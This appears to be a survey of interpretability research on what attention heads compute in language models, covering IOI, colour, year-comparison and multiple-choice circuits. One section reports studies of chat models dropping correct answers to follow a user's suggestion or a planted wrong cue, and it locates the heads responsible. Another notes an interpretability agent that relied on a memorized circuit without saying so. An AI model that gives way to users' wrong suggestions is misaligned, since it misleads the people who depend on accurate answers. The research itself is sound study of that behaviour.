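*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that traces a prediction backwards using one ordinary forward pass. UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to the logit of the chosen token. It divides a head's contribution among the positions the head attended to, and then among the earlier components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values. It treats MLP neurons in a similar way. The process repeats until all the contributions have been traced to the input tokens, and produces a list of paths showing which type of composition each step used.

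On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the best version of UNPACK gave the indirect object more credit than any other token 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues also checked three connections from the published circuit:

| Connection | Type | Expected heads in the top 100 | Median rank of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 95% | 1 |
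| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 96% | 2 |
| Previous token heads to induction heads | Key | 98% | 3 |

The middle two rows are parts of a single claim in the published account. The impressive ranks depend on knowing which type of composition to examine. Without that filter, MLP layers and early heads get a lot of credit just because many paths run through them.

UNPACK also ranks duplicate token heads first among the heads that feed the induction heads' queries. Wang and colleagues had patched paths into those queries at S2 and found no significant effect. Both results can be right, because UNPACK measures how much a component contributed to a calculation, not how the answer would change without it. So its paths are best used as suggestions for what to patch. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK only on the IOI task, in GPT-2 small and five Pythia models.

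### Asking AI agents what the heads do

All these methods return a list of heads or edges, sometimes with scores. The list can include an edge from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9 without showing that the edge carries the position of a repeated name. When researchers used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", it found an important route through the word "is". They still had to examine attention patterns and run path patching to work out what the heads on that route did.

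In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this stage too. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, the agent could inspect attention patterns, project activations onto the vocabulary and patch activations between prompts it had written. It proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, ran experiments and revised them. On the IOI task, for example, it wrote a prompt about a company and a client to test whether a head responded only to people. Claude then grouped the components by role, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched those in the original papers.

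The agent matched six published analyses fairly well, but rarely completely. It averaged 14 tool calls per component, yet did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in one step.

Some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the published labels. One paper had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

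A more serious problem is that the models had already memorized the answer to the IOI task. When asked about the circuit without being shown any experimental results, Claude Opus 4.1 listed its heads by number and described their roles. The list was almost entirely correct, except that it wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms.

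Rediscovering the IOI circuit is therefore no longer good evidence that an AI system can do this research. The same may be true of other published circuits. For a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results with shuffled copies. Accuracy on the IOI task fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern in the data.

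They also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their QK or OV weights should hardly affect the model's output, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI classes scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published classes, but in the Pythia-160M version of the IOI circuit there was almost no relationship. The test also covers only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

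## Whether the same heads work in other tasks and models

Researchers found the IOI circuit using one kind of sentence in one small model. If its heads perform their functions only on such sentences, researchers will need a new circuit for every task, and the collection of circuits may be no easier to understand than the model itself.

Reuse can mean that a specific head, such as 9.9 in GPT-2 small, matters for a second task, or that some head fills the same role in another task or model. Models trained separately can share only roles, because nothing in training links head 9.9 of one model to head 9.9 of another.

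### From names to colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first had to find the IOI circuit again in the larger model.

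They found all the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The one notable difference was that negative mover 19.1 attends to the second "John", whereas the negative movers in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary". Head 19.1 therefore lowers the wrong name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. It had a larger effect on the logit difference than any other head.

Each Colored Objects prompt began with a solved example, which was enough to make GPT-2 medium always answer with one of the three colours on offer. It chose the right one 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Path patching gave the following account:

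1. At the second "pencil", duplicate token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the first "pencil" or the token after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend mainly to the object in the question and the word "color". They carry this information into the queries of the mover heads.
3. Mover heads, chiefly 15.14 and 16.15, attend to the colours and copy the one they attend to most.

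In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to direct the mover heads' attention, away from a name in IOI and towards a colour in the coloured-objects task.

Merullo and colleagues tested the content gatherer heads by blocking these heads' attention from the last token to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9%.

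Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching and found 32 heads in the IOI circuit, the Colored Objects circuit, or both. Of these, 25 (78%) were in both. Three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They chose Colored Objects because it seemed to require a similar strategy to IOI, so 78% should not be used as an estimate for two tasks chosen at random.

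### Forcing the inhibition heads to work

The S-inhibition heads respond to Colored Objects prompts but don't help with the task. They spread their attention over the right colour, the wrong colours and the answer to the solved example, and patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Negative mover head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

Merullo and colleagues forced heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 to behave as they do in the IOI task. At the last token, they made the heads split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours.

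| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, but it isn't a way to improve the model because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, since a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help if researchers make it attend to the wrong answers.

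The mover heads, which the researchers did not modify, provide better evidence. On prompts the model already got right, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The negative mover can't have caused this, because the main movers are in the same layer as it or in earlier ones. The S-inhibition heads must therefore be able to direct the movers' attention among colours as well as names, as long as the S-inhibition heads themselves attend to the right places.

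The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium don't do this without intervention. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the content gatherer heads, in layers 11 to 13, finish identifying the object too late for the S-inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, to use that information.

### How far the overlap extends

Merullo and colleagues also traced two less similar tasks in GPT-2 medium. To complete "The capital of France is", the model uses seven late heads that attend to the country and raise the score of its capital. Four of these heads are also movers in both IOI and Colored Objects. Most of the other components are MLP layers, so only a quarter of the whole circuit overlaps. In a year-comparison task, three of the circuit's 18 components also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. The overlap is therefore largest where tasks share a step, such as fetching an answer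 from earlier in the text.

In larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI with the ten for Colored Objects. In GPT-2 large, the two sets shared five heads, all of them movers. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, although four of the top IOI heads also acted as movers on Colored Objects prompts and a fifth acted as a negative mover. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

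### Comparing years

The year task is the Greater-Than task on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. It comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and scored it by the total probability of numbers above the start year minus that of the rest. The model averaged 81.7 percentage points on 10,000 prompts.

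Path patching, with the start year changed to one ending in 01 so that almost any continuation is valid, identified seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend from the end of the prompt to "32", the last two digits of the original start year, and write a vector that raises the score of 32 itself. On their own, these heads would make the model repeat the start year.

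The MLP layers make the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of numbers above 32, and layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 numbers above 32. Layer 8 works mainly through the later layers. Patching its direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its routes through the other MLP layers reduced it by 39%. No single neuron in layer 10 can make the comparison, because a neuron always raises and lowers the same outputs in the same proportions, but the ten most important neurons added together roughly can.

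The score was 72.7 points, or about 89% of the original, when the circuit received the normal prompts and everything else received the 01 prompts. Swapping the two sets of prompts lowered the score to −36.6 points.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are in both this circuit and the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, although Merullo and colleagues write that the two circuits share essentially no heads. Wang and colleagues classify both heads as induction heads. The overlap may arise because the prompt's last token, "17", appeared earlier, followed by "32", so an induction head should attend to "32". Merullo and colleagues found induction heads doing this in GPT-2 medium. The same heads can therefore supply a name's position in one task and a start year in another.

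Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP layer and two heads raised the figure to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. When a sentence gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a later year, through the same heads and MLP layers. It also fails to use the circuit in some cases where it would help. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits, the model repeats YY and relies on other components. The model therefore uses the circuit in more than one template, but not for every comparison of numbers.

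The Python documentation circuit, which researchers have used to test automated searches, shows what heads can do without MLP layers. Heimersheim and Janiak described it in 2023 in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Suppose a function takes the arguments load, size and files, and its documentation has covered load and size. The model then has to name files. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, in the last layer, attend to files in the function's definition and copy it, much as name movers copy names. Earlier heads help them find the right place in the list. The task needs only matching and copying, whereas comparing years needs a calculation on what the heads have fetched.

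### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is the Chinchilla study that Yao and Prakash summarize. The researchers used exam questions with four options, labelled A to D, and separated the ability to identify the right answer from the ability to give its letter. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when they scored it on the text of the options, so it could identify some answers without being able to give their letters. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters, and the researchers studied how it chose the letter, not how it identified the answer.

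Thirteen of the 45 components with the largest direct contributions are MLP layers, although Yao and Prakash describe all 45 as heads. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 45 with outputs from a question with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer's letter.

The most informative of these heads are the correct letter heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's score. Another set of heads, led by head 24.18, attends to the text of the right option and provides input to the queries of the correct letter heads. Lieberum and colleagues called these heads content gatherers, and Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name for similar heads in GPT-2 medium. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions.

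Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads match on. Each query and key has 128 numbers, but three dimensions were enough to reproduce the heads' effect when choosing between A, B, C and D. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and changed the prompts to find out:

| Change to the prompt | Result of patching with the three dimensions |
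|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introduction | Little change |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Recovers a third to a half of the difference in loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | No visible contribution, and the model itself does badly |

The account therefore holds only in part when the labels change. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were closer to their average values, so they distinguished the options less strongly. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use a fairly general list-position feature and something specific to the letters A to D. They couldn't say how the heads would respond to a list labelled 1, 2, C and D.

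The methods for finding heads also worked on a model several hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. Establishing what the heads do was harder. The original questions always listed A first and B second, so tests on them could not have revealed the limits of the description.

### One set of heads behind several biases

Later studies have looked for shared heads in newer models. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined why chat models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions. They added a cue that pointed to a wrong option without real evidence. The cue was a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or an example that answered the same question incorrectly.

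For each question where the cue changed a right answer to the suggested wrong one, they replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the prompt without the cue. They ranked heads by how many answers each one restored, then patched the top eight together on other questions:

| Model | Wrong answers reversed by the top eight heads |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% |
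| Gemma-2-9B | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads.

To check whether the top eight heads were just a mixture of heads for separate biases, Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth. These heads still reversed 81% to 98% of the changes in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma, while random sets averaged 1% to 6%. This suggests that the same heads serve several kinds of cue within a model. The role recurs across model families, but the particular heads don't, and in Qwen-2.5-14B the role is spread across more heads.

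Closely related models are an exception. Head 17.24, the main head in Llama-3.1-8B, has the same number as a head that other researchers had linked to persuasion in the model's predecessor, Llama-3-8B.

### Old heads in a new format

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, creates these heads. They copied the query and output weights of six cue-following heads from a pretrained Llama model into a version trained on conversations. The altered model gave the suggested wrong answer on 81% or 82% of prompts, barely up from 80%, so the difference between the models doesn't lie in those weights.

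Next they fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no cues. It then followed cues on 86% to 94% of the test prompts in chat format, more than the model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples. The eight heads they had found in Meta's own chat model reversed 54% to 73% of the new errors, compared with at most 3% for random heads, so a little fine-tuning on the chat format was enough to bring existing heads into use.

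The final training stage, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two families of models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. When the cue was a user's suggestion, the swap moved each version's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

The first controls for this experiment failed in one family, where some random sets of layers shifted behaviour just as much. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the main cue-following head. The second controls excluded the circuit's layers, and every random set shifted behaviour by less than 30% of the difference.

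The shared heads matter much less outside multiple choice. On open questions where the user stated a wrong belief, patching these heads reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, while patching random sets of heads reversed up to 7.1%. In Llama, patching the shared heads reversed 4 of 56 changed answers, one more than the best random set. The circuit may explain how models choose between options under pressure better than it explains agreement with users in general.

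### Rules supplied in the prompt

IOI relies on regularities that a model learned in training. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, instead studied rules that a model has to work out from examples in the prompt. Each example had three arbitrary tokens, and the third repeated the first under the ABA rule or the second under the ABB rule. Yang and colleagues had described a circuit for this in 2025. In this circuit, one set of heads converts tokens into variables, a second continues the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads find the token to output.

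Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Wessel found mostly the same leading heads throughout, but their effects grew. On ABB prompts, the effect of head 14.0, which continues the pattern, rose from 0.9 to 7.4.

To see whether the heads already worked with few examples, Wessel copied their outputs from ten-example prompts into prompts with one example or none:

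| Prompt | Rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | ABA | 17% | 88% |
| One example | ABB | 57% | 93% |
| No examples | ABA | 1% | 56% |
| No examples | ABB | 8% | 73% |

With no examples, patching 16 of the model's 208 heads was enough to produce these gains, while patching random heads left ABA accuracy below 1%.

Some of the improvement could come from copying the answer, since the retrieval heads' outputs may already contain it. Patching those heads alone gave 67% on ABA prompts with one example, but 18% with none. Wessel also patched the pattern-continuing heads using prompts with completely different tokens, which can't supply the answer. On one-example ABA prompts, Llama 3.1 8B reached 83% whether or not the tokens matched. In Gemma and Qwen 3 4B, mismatched tokens gave about 69% and 52% of the gain from matched ones. These heads therefore carry something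 closer to a rule than to a particular word, although part of the gain in Gemma and Qwen depended on matching tokens.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, found less evidence of a reusable part when they studied if-then rules. They told models to output "dog" if a number was greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, to find out whether one part of the model tests the condition and another turns the result into an answer. They patched the residual stream at the last token using prompts with the two answers swapped, so that a true condition did not always mean the answer was "dog".

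In Gemma-3-4B, patches followed the condition at layers 20 to 22 and the answer word from layer 23 on. Tests in three models and six languages isolated the condition in 17 of 18 model-language combinations.

The answer stage was less general. A direction that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly did the same in Tamil and Chinese prompts, but it switched "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. No heads specialized in applying the rule's mapping from condition to answer. In Gemma-3-4B, the same few heads mattered most whether the researchers changed the condition or the mapping. The researchers used random directions and unrelated prompts as controls, but did not test random sets of heads.

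### IOI in Gemma-3-4B

Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for the IOI name-mover heads in Gemma-3-4B. The strongest head recovered only 0.27 of the logit difference, and three of the top ten heads showed no sign of copying names. In Munigety's replication on GPT-2 small, restoring head 9.9 alone recovered the full logit difference. The two studies used different pairs of prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the computation seems to be distributed much more widely across heads in Gemma.

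None of the ten movers was in the layers that carry the truth of the condition, while three were among the ten heads that Thavarasa and Sukumar had linked to the answer stage. They call this suggestive, which may overstate the evidence. Movers are usually in late layers, and the answer-stage heads came from eight late layers with eight heads each. Two random sets of ten heads from those layers would share one or two by chance.

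### New heads in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached a different conclusion about post-training. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in mathematical models before and after the models were trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They called a head emergent if it was only in the later circuit.

Training on worked solutions added many such heads, about half of them within 100 steps, and most persisted. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, added fewer, and these appeared and disappeared as the model's reward fluctuated.

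To test whether the new heads caused better reasoning, Park and colleagues set the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero in two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are percentages on two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC:

| Heads removed | 1.5B model, AIME | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
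| Emergent | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| From the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In Park and colleagues' table, removing the emergent heads does not consistently lower performance, although they write that it does. In the smaller model, the AIME score fell by the equivalent of one problem in 30, and removing heads from the original circuit lowered the AMC score more. In the larger model, the AIME score rose by 13 points. The comparison also lacks random sets of heads, and zero ablation can do damage unrelated to the information a head carries, which may be why removing the trivia heads reduced the smaller model's scores to zero.

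Some emergent heads may also respond to the style of an answer rather than to the mathematics, because Park and colleagues built the circuits by contrasting typical openings from the two kinds of model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine". A head that already did the same job can also be missing from a circuit because its score fell below the cutoff. The experiments on cues show how easily a test could miss existing behavior. Most of the pretrained models that Gupta and colleagues tested often followed cues in plain text but seemed not to in chat format, because they could barely answer questions in it.

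## Why one head is not one function

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small help with both the Mary-and-John task and comparing years, and they may do the same thing in each. Other heads do several unrelated things, so a label based on one task describes only part of what they do. Several heads may also share a function that none of them performs alone. In either case, the attention head may be the wrong unit for explaining a model.

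### Three behaviours in one head

Researchers at Anthropic had already studied an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps the model keep track of the width of the current line of text. Luger and colleagues then examined the head on general text and found that it does three things:

- From a newline, it attends to an earlier newline. This is the behaviour that researchers already knew about, and heads in the previous layer that count characters contribute to it.
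- In years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit, it attends from the last three digits to the "1". In 1776, for example, it attends from "776" to "1".
- In long words that the tokenizer splits, it often attends from one piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

These behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers looked at. But tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar activations, so the head might treat all three cases alike. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote the most. They labelled these points using simple rules about tokens and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA did not use the labels, yet the behaviours formed separate clusters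 within the first few components in all three sets.

Clusters in a PCA plot only suggest that a head has several functions. The clusters can be far apart along directions that don't affect the attention score, and the plot can omit directions where real differences lie. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they haven't run the more direct test they describe, which is to replace the head with three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original's output.

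The head's behaviour with years also has an odd limit. On individual examples, the head matched a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off, which neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed. A description of a head can therefore fit every example researchers inspect and still be wrong about other inputs.

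This head is among the clearest examples Luger and colleagues found, and they think another head in the same model may have just one general function. But polysemantic heads are probably common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that they make up at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small.

### Why a head differs from a neuron

A polysemantic neuron normally implies superposition, but a polysemantic head does not. The difference lies in what each can write:

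    neuron output = a × w
    head output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

A neuron multiplies one number by one fixed vector, so one that responds to both cars and dogs writes along the same direction for both. Later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart, an arrangement called superposition.

A head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 independent directions. It could use some of them for line widths and others for pieces of words, and later components could tell them apart from the head's output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works this way or also shares its behaviours with other heads.

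Even a neuron can be in superposition with components that aren't neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to three unrelated kinds of phrase, with no other neuron active to distinguish them. The model still made sensible predictions for each, because its output layer combined the neuron's signal with the rest of the residual stream. Anthropic calls this superposition between a neuron and the residual stream.

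### One function across several heads

Luger and colleagues suspect that models also spread single functions over several heads, which they call attention superposition, but they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are examined together. The line-width heads don't qualify because each one can also be interpreted on its own, even though they produce a complex behaviour together.

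The main evidence comes from toy models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens, in which certain three-token patterns appeared more often than chance. The patterns resembled "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head can't handle both without errors because its OV circuit receives only "keep". When there were more such patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

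Some made-up numbers show how two heads could handle three phrases. Suppose the third is "keep … under wraps", and each head changes the logits as follows when it attends to "keep":

| Heads attending to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only (from "in") | +4 | −4 | +2 |
| B only (from "at") | −4 | +4 | +2 |
| A and B (from "under") | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The model gets all three phrases right. But a researcher who looked only at head A would see it attend from "under" to "keep" and promote "mind", and would probably call that a mistake.

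The 2024 update describes a second toy model, in which Anthropic generated five attention patterns, each with its own OV matrix, and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output. The model had to mix the five into two, and it arranged them in a regular geometry much like the one in which small networks store more features than they have neurons. This depended on the OV matrices being mostly zeros, and the researchers tended not to see superposition with dense matrices.

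Both experiments gave the model fewer heads than it needed, so they show that attention superposition is possible but leave open whether it happens in models trained on ordinary text. The choice of patterns may also be misleading. A commenter on *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, a follow-up project, argued that a one-layer attention model is not really a set of three-token patterns, so there is no reason for each pattern to have its own head. A co-author largely agreed and was less impressed by the work in retrospect. *Gated Attention Blocks* introduced a modified attention layer that can gather each pattern back into a single head, but tested it on the same kind of toy data.

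*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest example in a model trained on real text, a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Training favours a set in which only a few pieces matter on any given input and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output.

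In this model, head 1.1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. One query piece and one key piece produce most of this behaviour, and both also have substantial weights in other heads of the same layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks. This second pair directs attention to recent boundaries in the text in most of the layer's heads. Head 1.1 therefore takes part in at least two behaviours and shares both with other heads in the layer.

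This still falls short of what Luger and colleagues are looking for, because head 1.1 is recognizable by itself as a previous token head. The heads also seem to read largely different information from the previous token, although Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. The heads may share a rule for where to attend but serve different functions.

### Finding the channel between two heads

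Two heads can also communicate through a small part of what the first one writes. This explains why Elhage and colleagues' score for links between heads, called the composition score, works poorly on whole heads in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues write the score as

    CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the later head's QK or OV matrix, and the size ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (W₁ comes first because the paper treats the residual stream as a row vector.)

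To examine the parts of a head separately, Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

    W = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part takes the stream's component along the direction u_i, multiplies it by s_i and writes the result along v_i. The u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts, numbered from zero, largest first, so 8.10.1 is the second-largest part of head 8.10.

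It follows from these definitions that the square of a whole head's score is a weighted average of the squares of its parts' scores:

    CS(head)² = Σ_i s_i² CS(part i)² / Σ_i s_i²

Suppose a head has 64 parts of equal size, of which 63 score 0.10 with some later head and one scores 0.50. The strong part raises the whole head's score only from 0.10 to 0.12, and small differences between unrelated pairs of heads could easily hide that increase.

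The real heads show such outliers. Part 8.6.2 composes with name mover 9.9 far more strongly than the other parts of head 8.6 do, at five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads also have one dominant part, and duplicate token head 3.0 composes with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts. On random tokens, those two parts separate repeated tokens from new ones. Much of the IOI circuit can be found from the weights alone, starting from a single part of head 7.9. The method found no such outliers for key composition between previous token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so not every connection is this narrow.

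To test whether the parts matter, Merullo and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured how much more name mover head 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the top-scoring part of an S-inhibition head usually reduced this gap by 7% to 14%, though doing so in head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the top-scoring part of each S-inhibition head lowered the gap from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only each head's largest part lowered it to 0.04. The signal that steers the name mover therefore lies outside the largest part of each head's output.

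### A direction that selects the first or second name

Each part of a head writes along a single direction, so a researcher can set its signal by hand. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction for one of its parts, 8.10.1. They used 200 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, 100 that named the subject first and 100 that named the indirect object first.

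Scaling the vector one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name in both sets of prompts, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second. The change helped or hurt the model depending on which name was the subject. Since the researchers had replaced the head's whole output, that output could not pass on the identity of either name. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect. The result supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the S-inhibition heads carry a position signal, and it shows that one direction is enough to carry that signal.

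Merullo and colleagues then tested how the model chooses among more than two items. In their Laundry List task, a prompt names several objects to buy, then lists all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. They tested lists of 3 to 20 objects, with 250 prompts for each length. GPT-2 small became less accurate as the lists grew, and it tended to name the last object whether or not that was correct.

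Changing one part could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object, but changing three parts together could also move it to objects in between. Each position in the list had its own region in this three-dimensional space, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and began to break up. This may be one reason the model struggles with long lists.

To see whether a better signal would help, the researchers set the three parts to values from the region for the correct position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. This shows that the name mover can retrieve more items than the model normally manages if it receives the right signal. It is not a practical way to improve the model, because choosing the values requires knowing the answer's position.

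### The signal behind a single attention choice

The composition score depends only on the weights, so it can't show which channels a head uses on a particular prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, decomposed the QK matrix instead. This splits the attention score between a destination i and a source j into 64 terms:

    score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

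The largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less counts as noise, and the remaining terms are the signal. If the terms were 9, 6, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four would add up to −0.5, so the signal would be the first two. In GPT-2 small, when a head gave most of its attention to one token, the signal usually had 20 or fewer terms and often just two or three. Results were similar on ordinary text.

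The terms also fit what researchers already knew about the heads. Previous token head 4.11 relies mainly on one term, while S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six. Duplicate token head 3.0 uses many, as expected, because it has to compare whole tokens.

Franco and Crovella traced these signals back from the name movers on 256 IOI prompts. At each step they kept the earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the signal. About half of the heads in the most frequent connections were in the published circuit, and these covered 69% of it. The trace also found early heads that write to the indirect object's position and so affect the name movers' keys. Zhang and colleagues later linked this to some of the model's errors.

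Removing a traced signal usually made the model worse at the task, and doubling it usually made the model better. These edits were tiny. An edit to a single head's input generally left the residual stream there with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original. But the tracing leaves out MLP layers and covers only cases where a head gives more than half of its attention to one token.

In a later paper, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, gave the problem a stricter definition. According to their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the aim is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace they write to, without which the head would not have attended to the token. The softmax makes this hard to calculate, so they used a linear measure:

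    relative attention = score(i, j) − average score of the other sources

This quantity is positive whenever a source receives more than an equal share of the attention, and it splits exactly into contributions from earlier components. The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts. It also identified signals that make heads attend to a default token.

### Different circuits for different prompts

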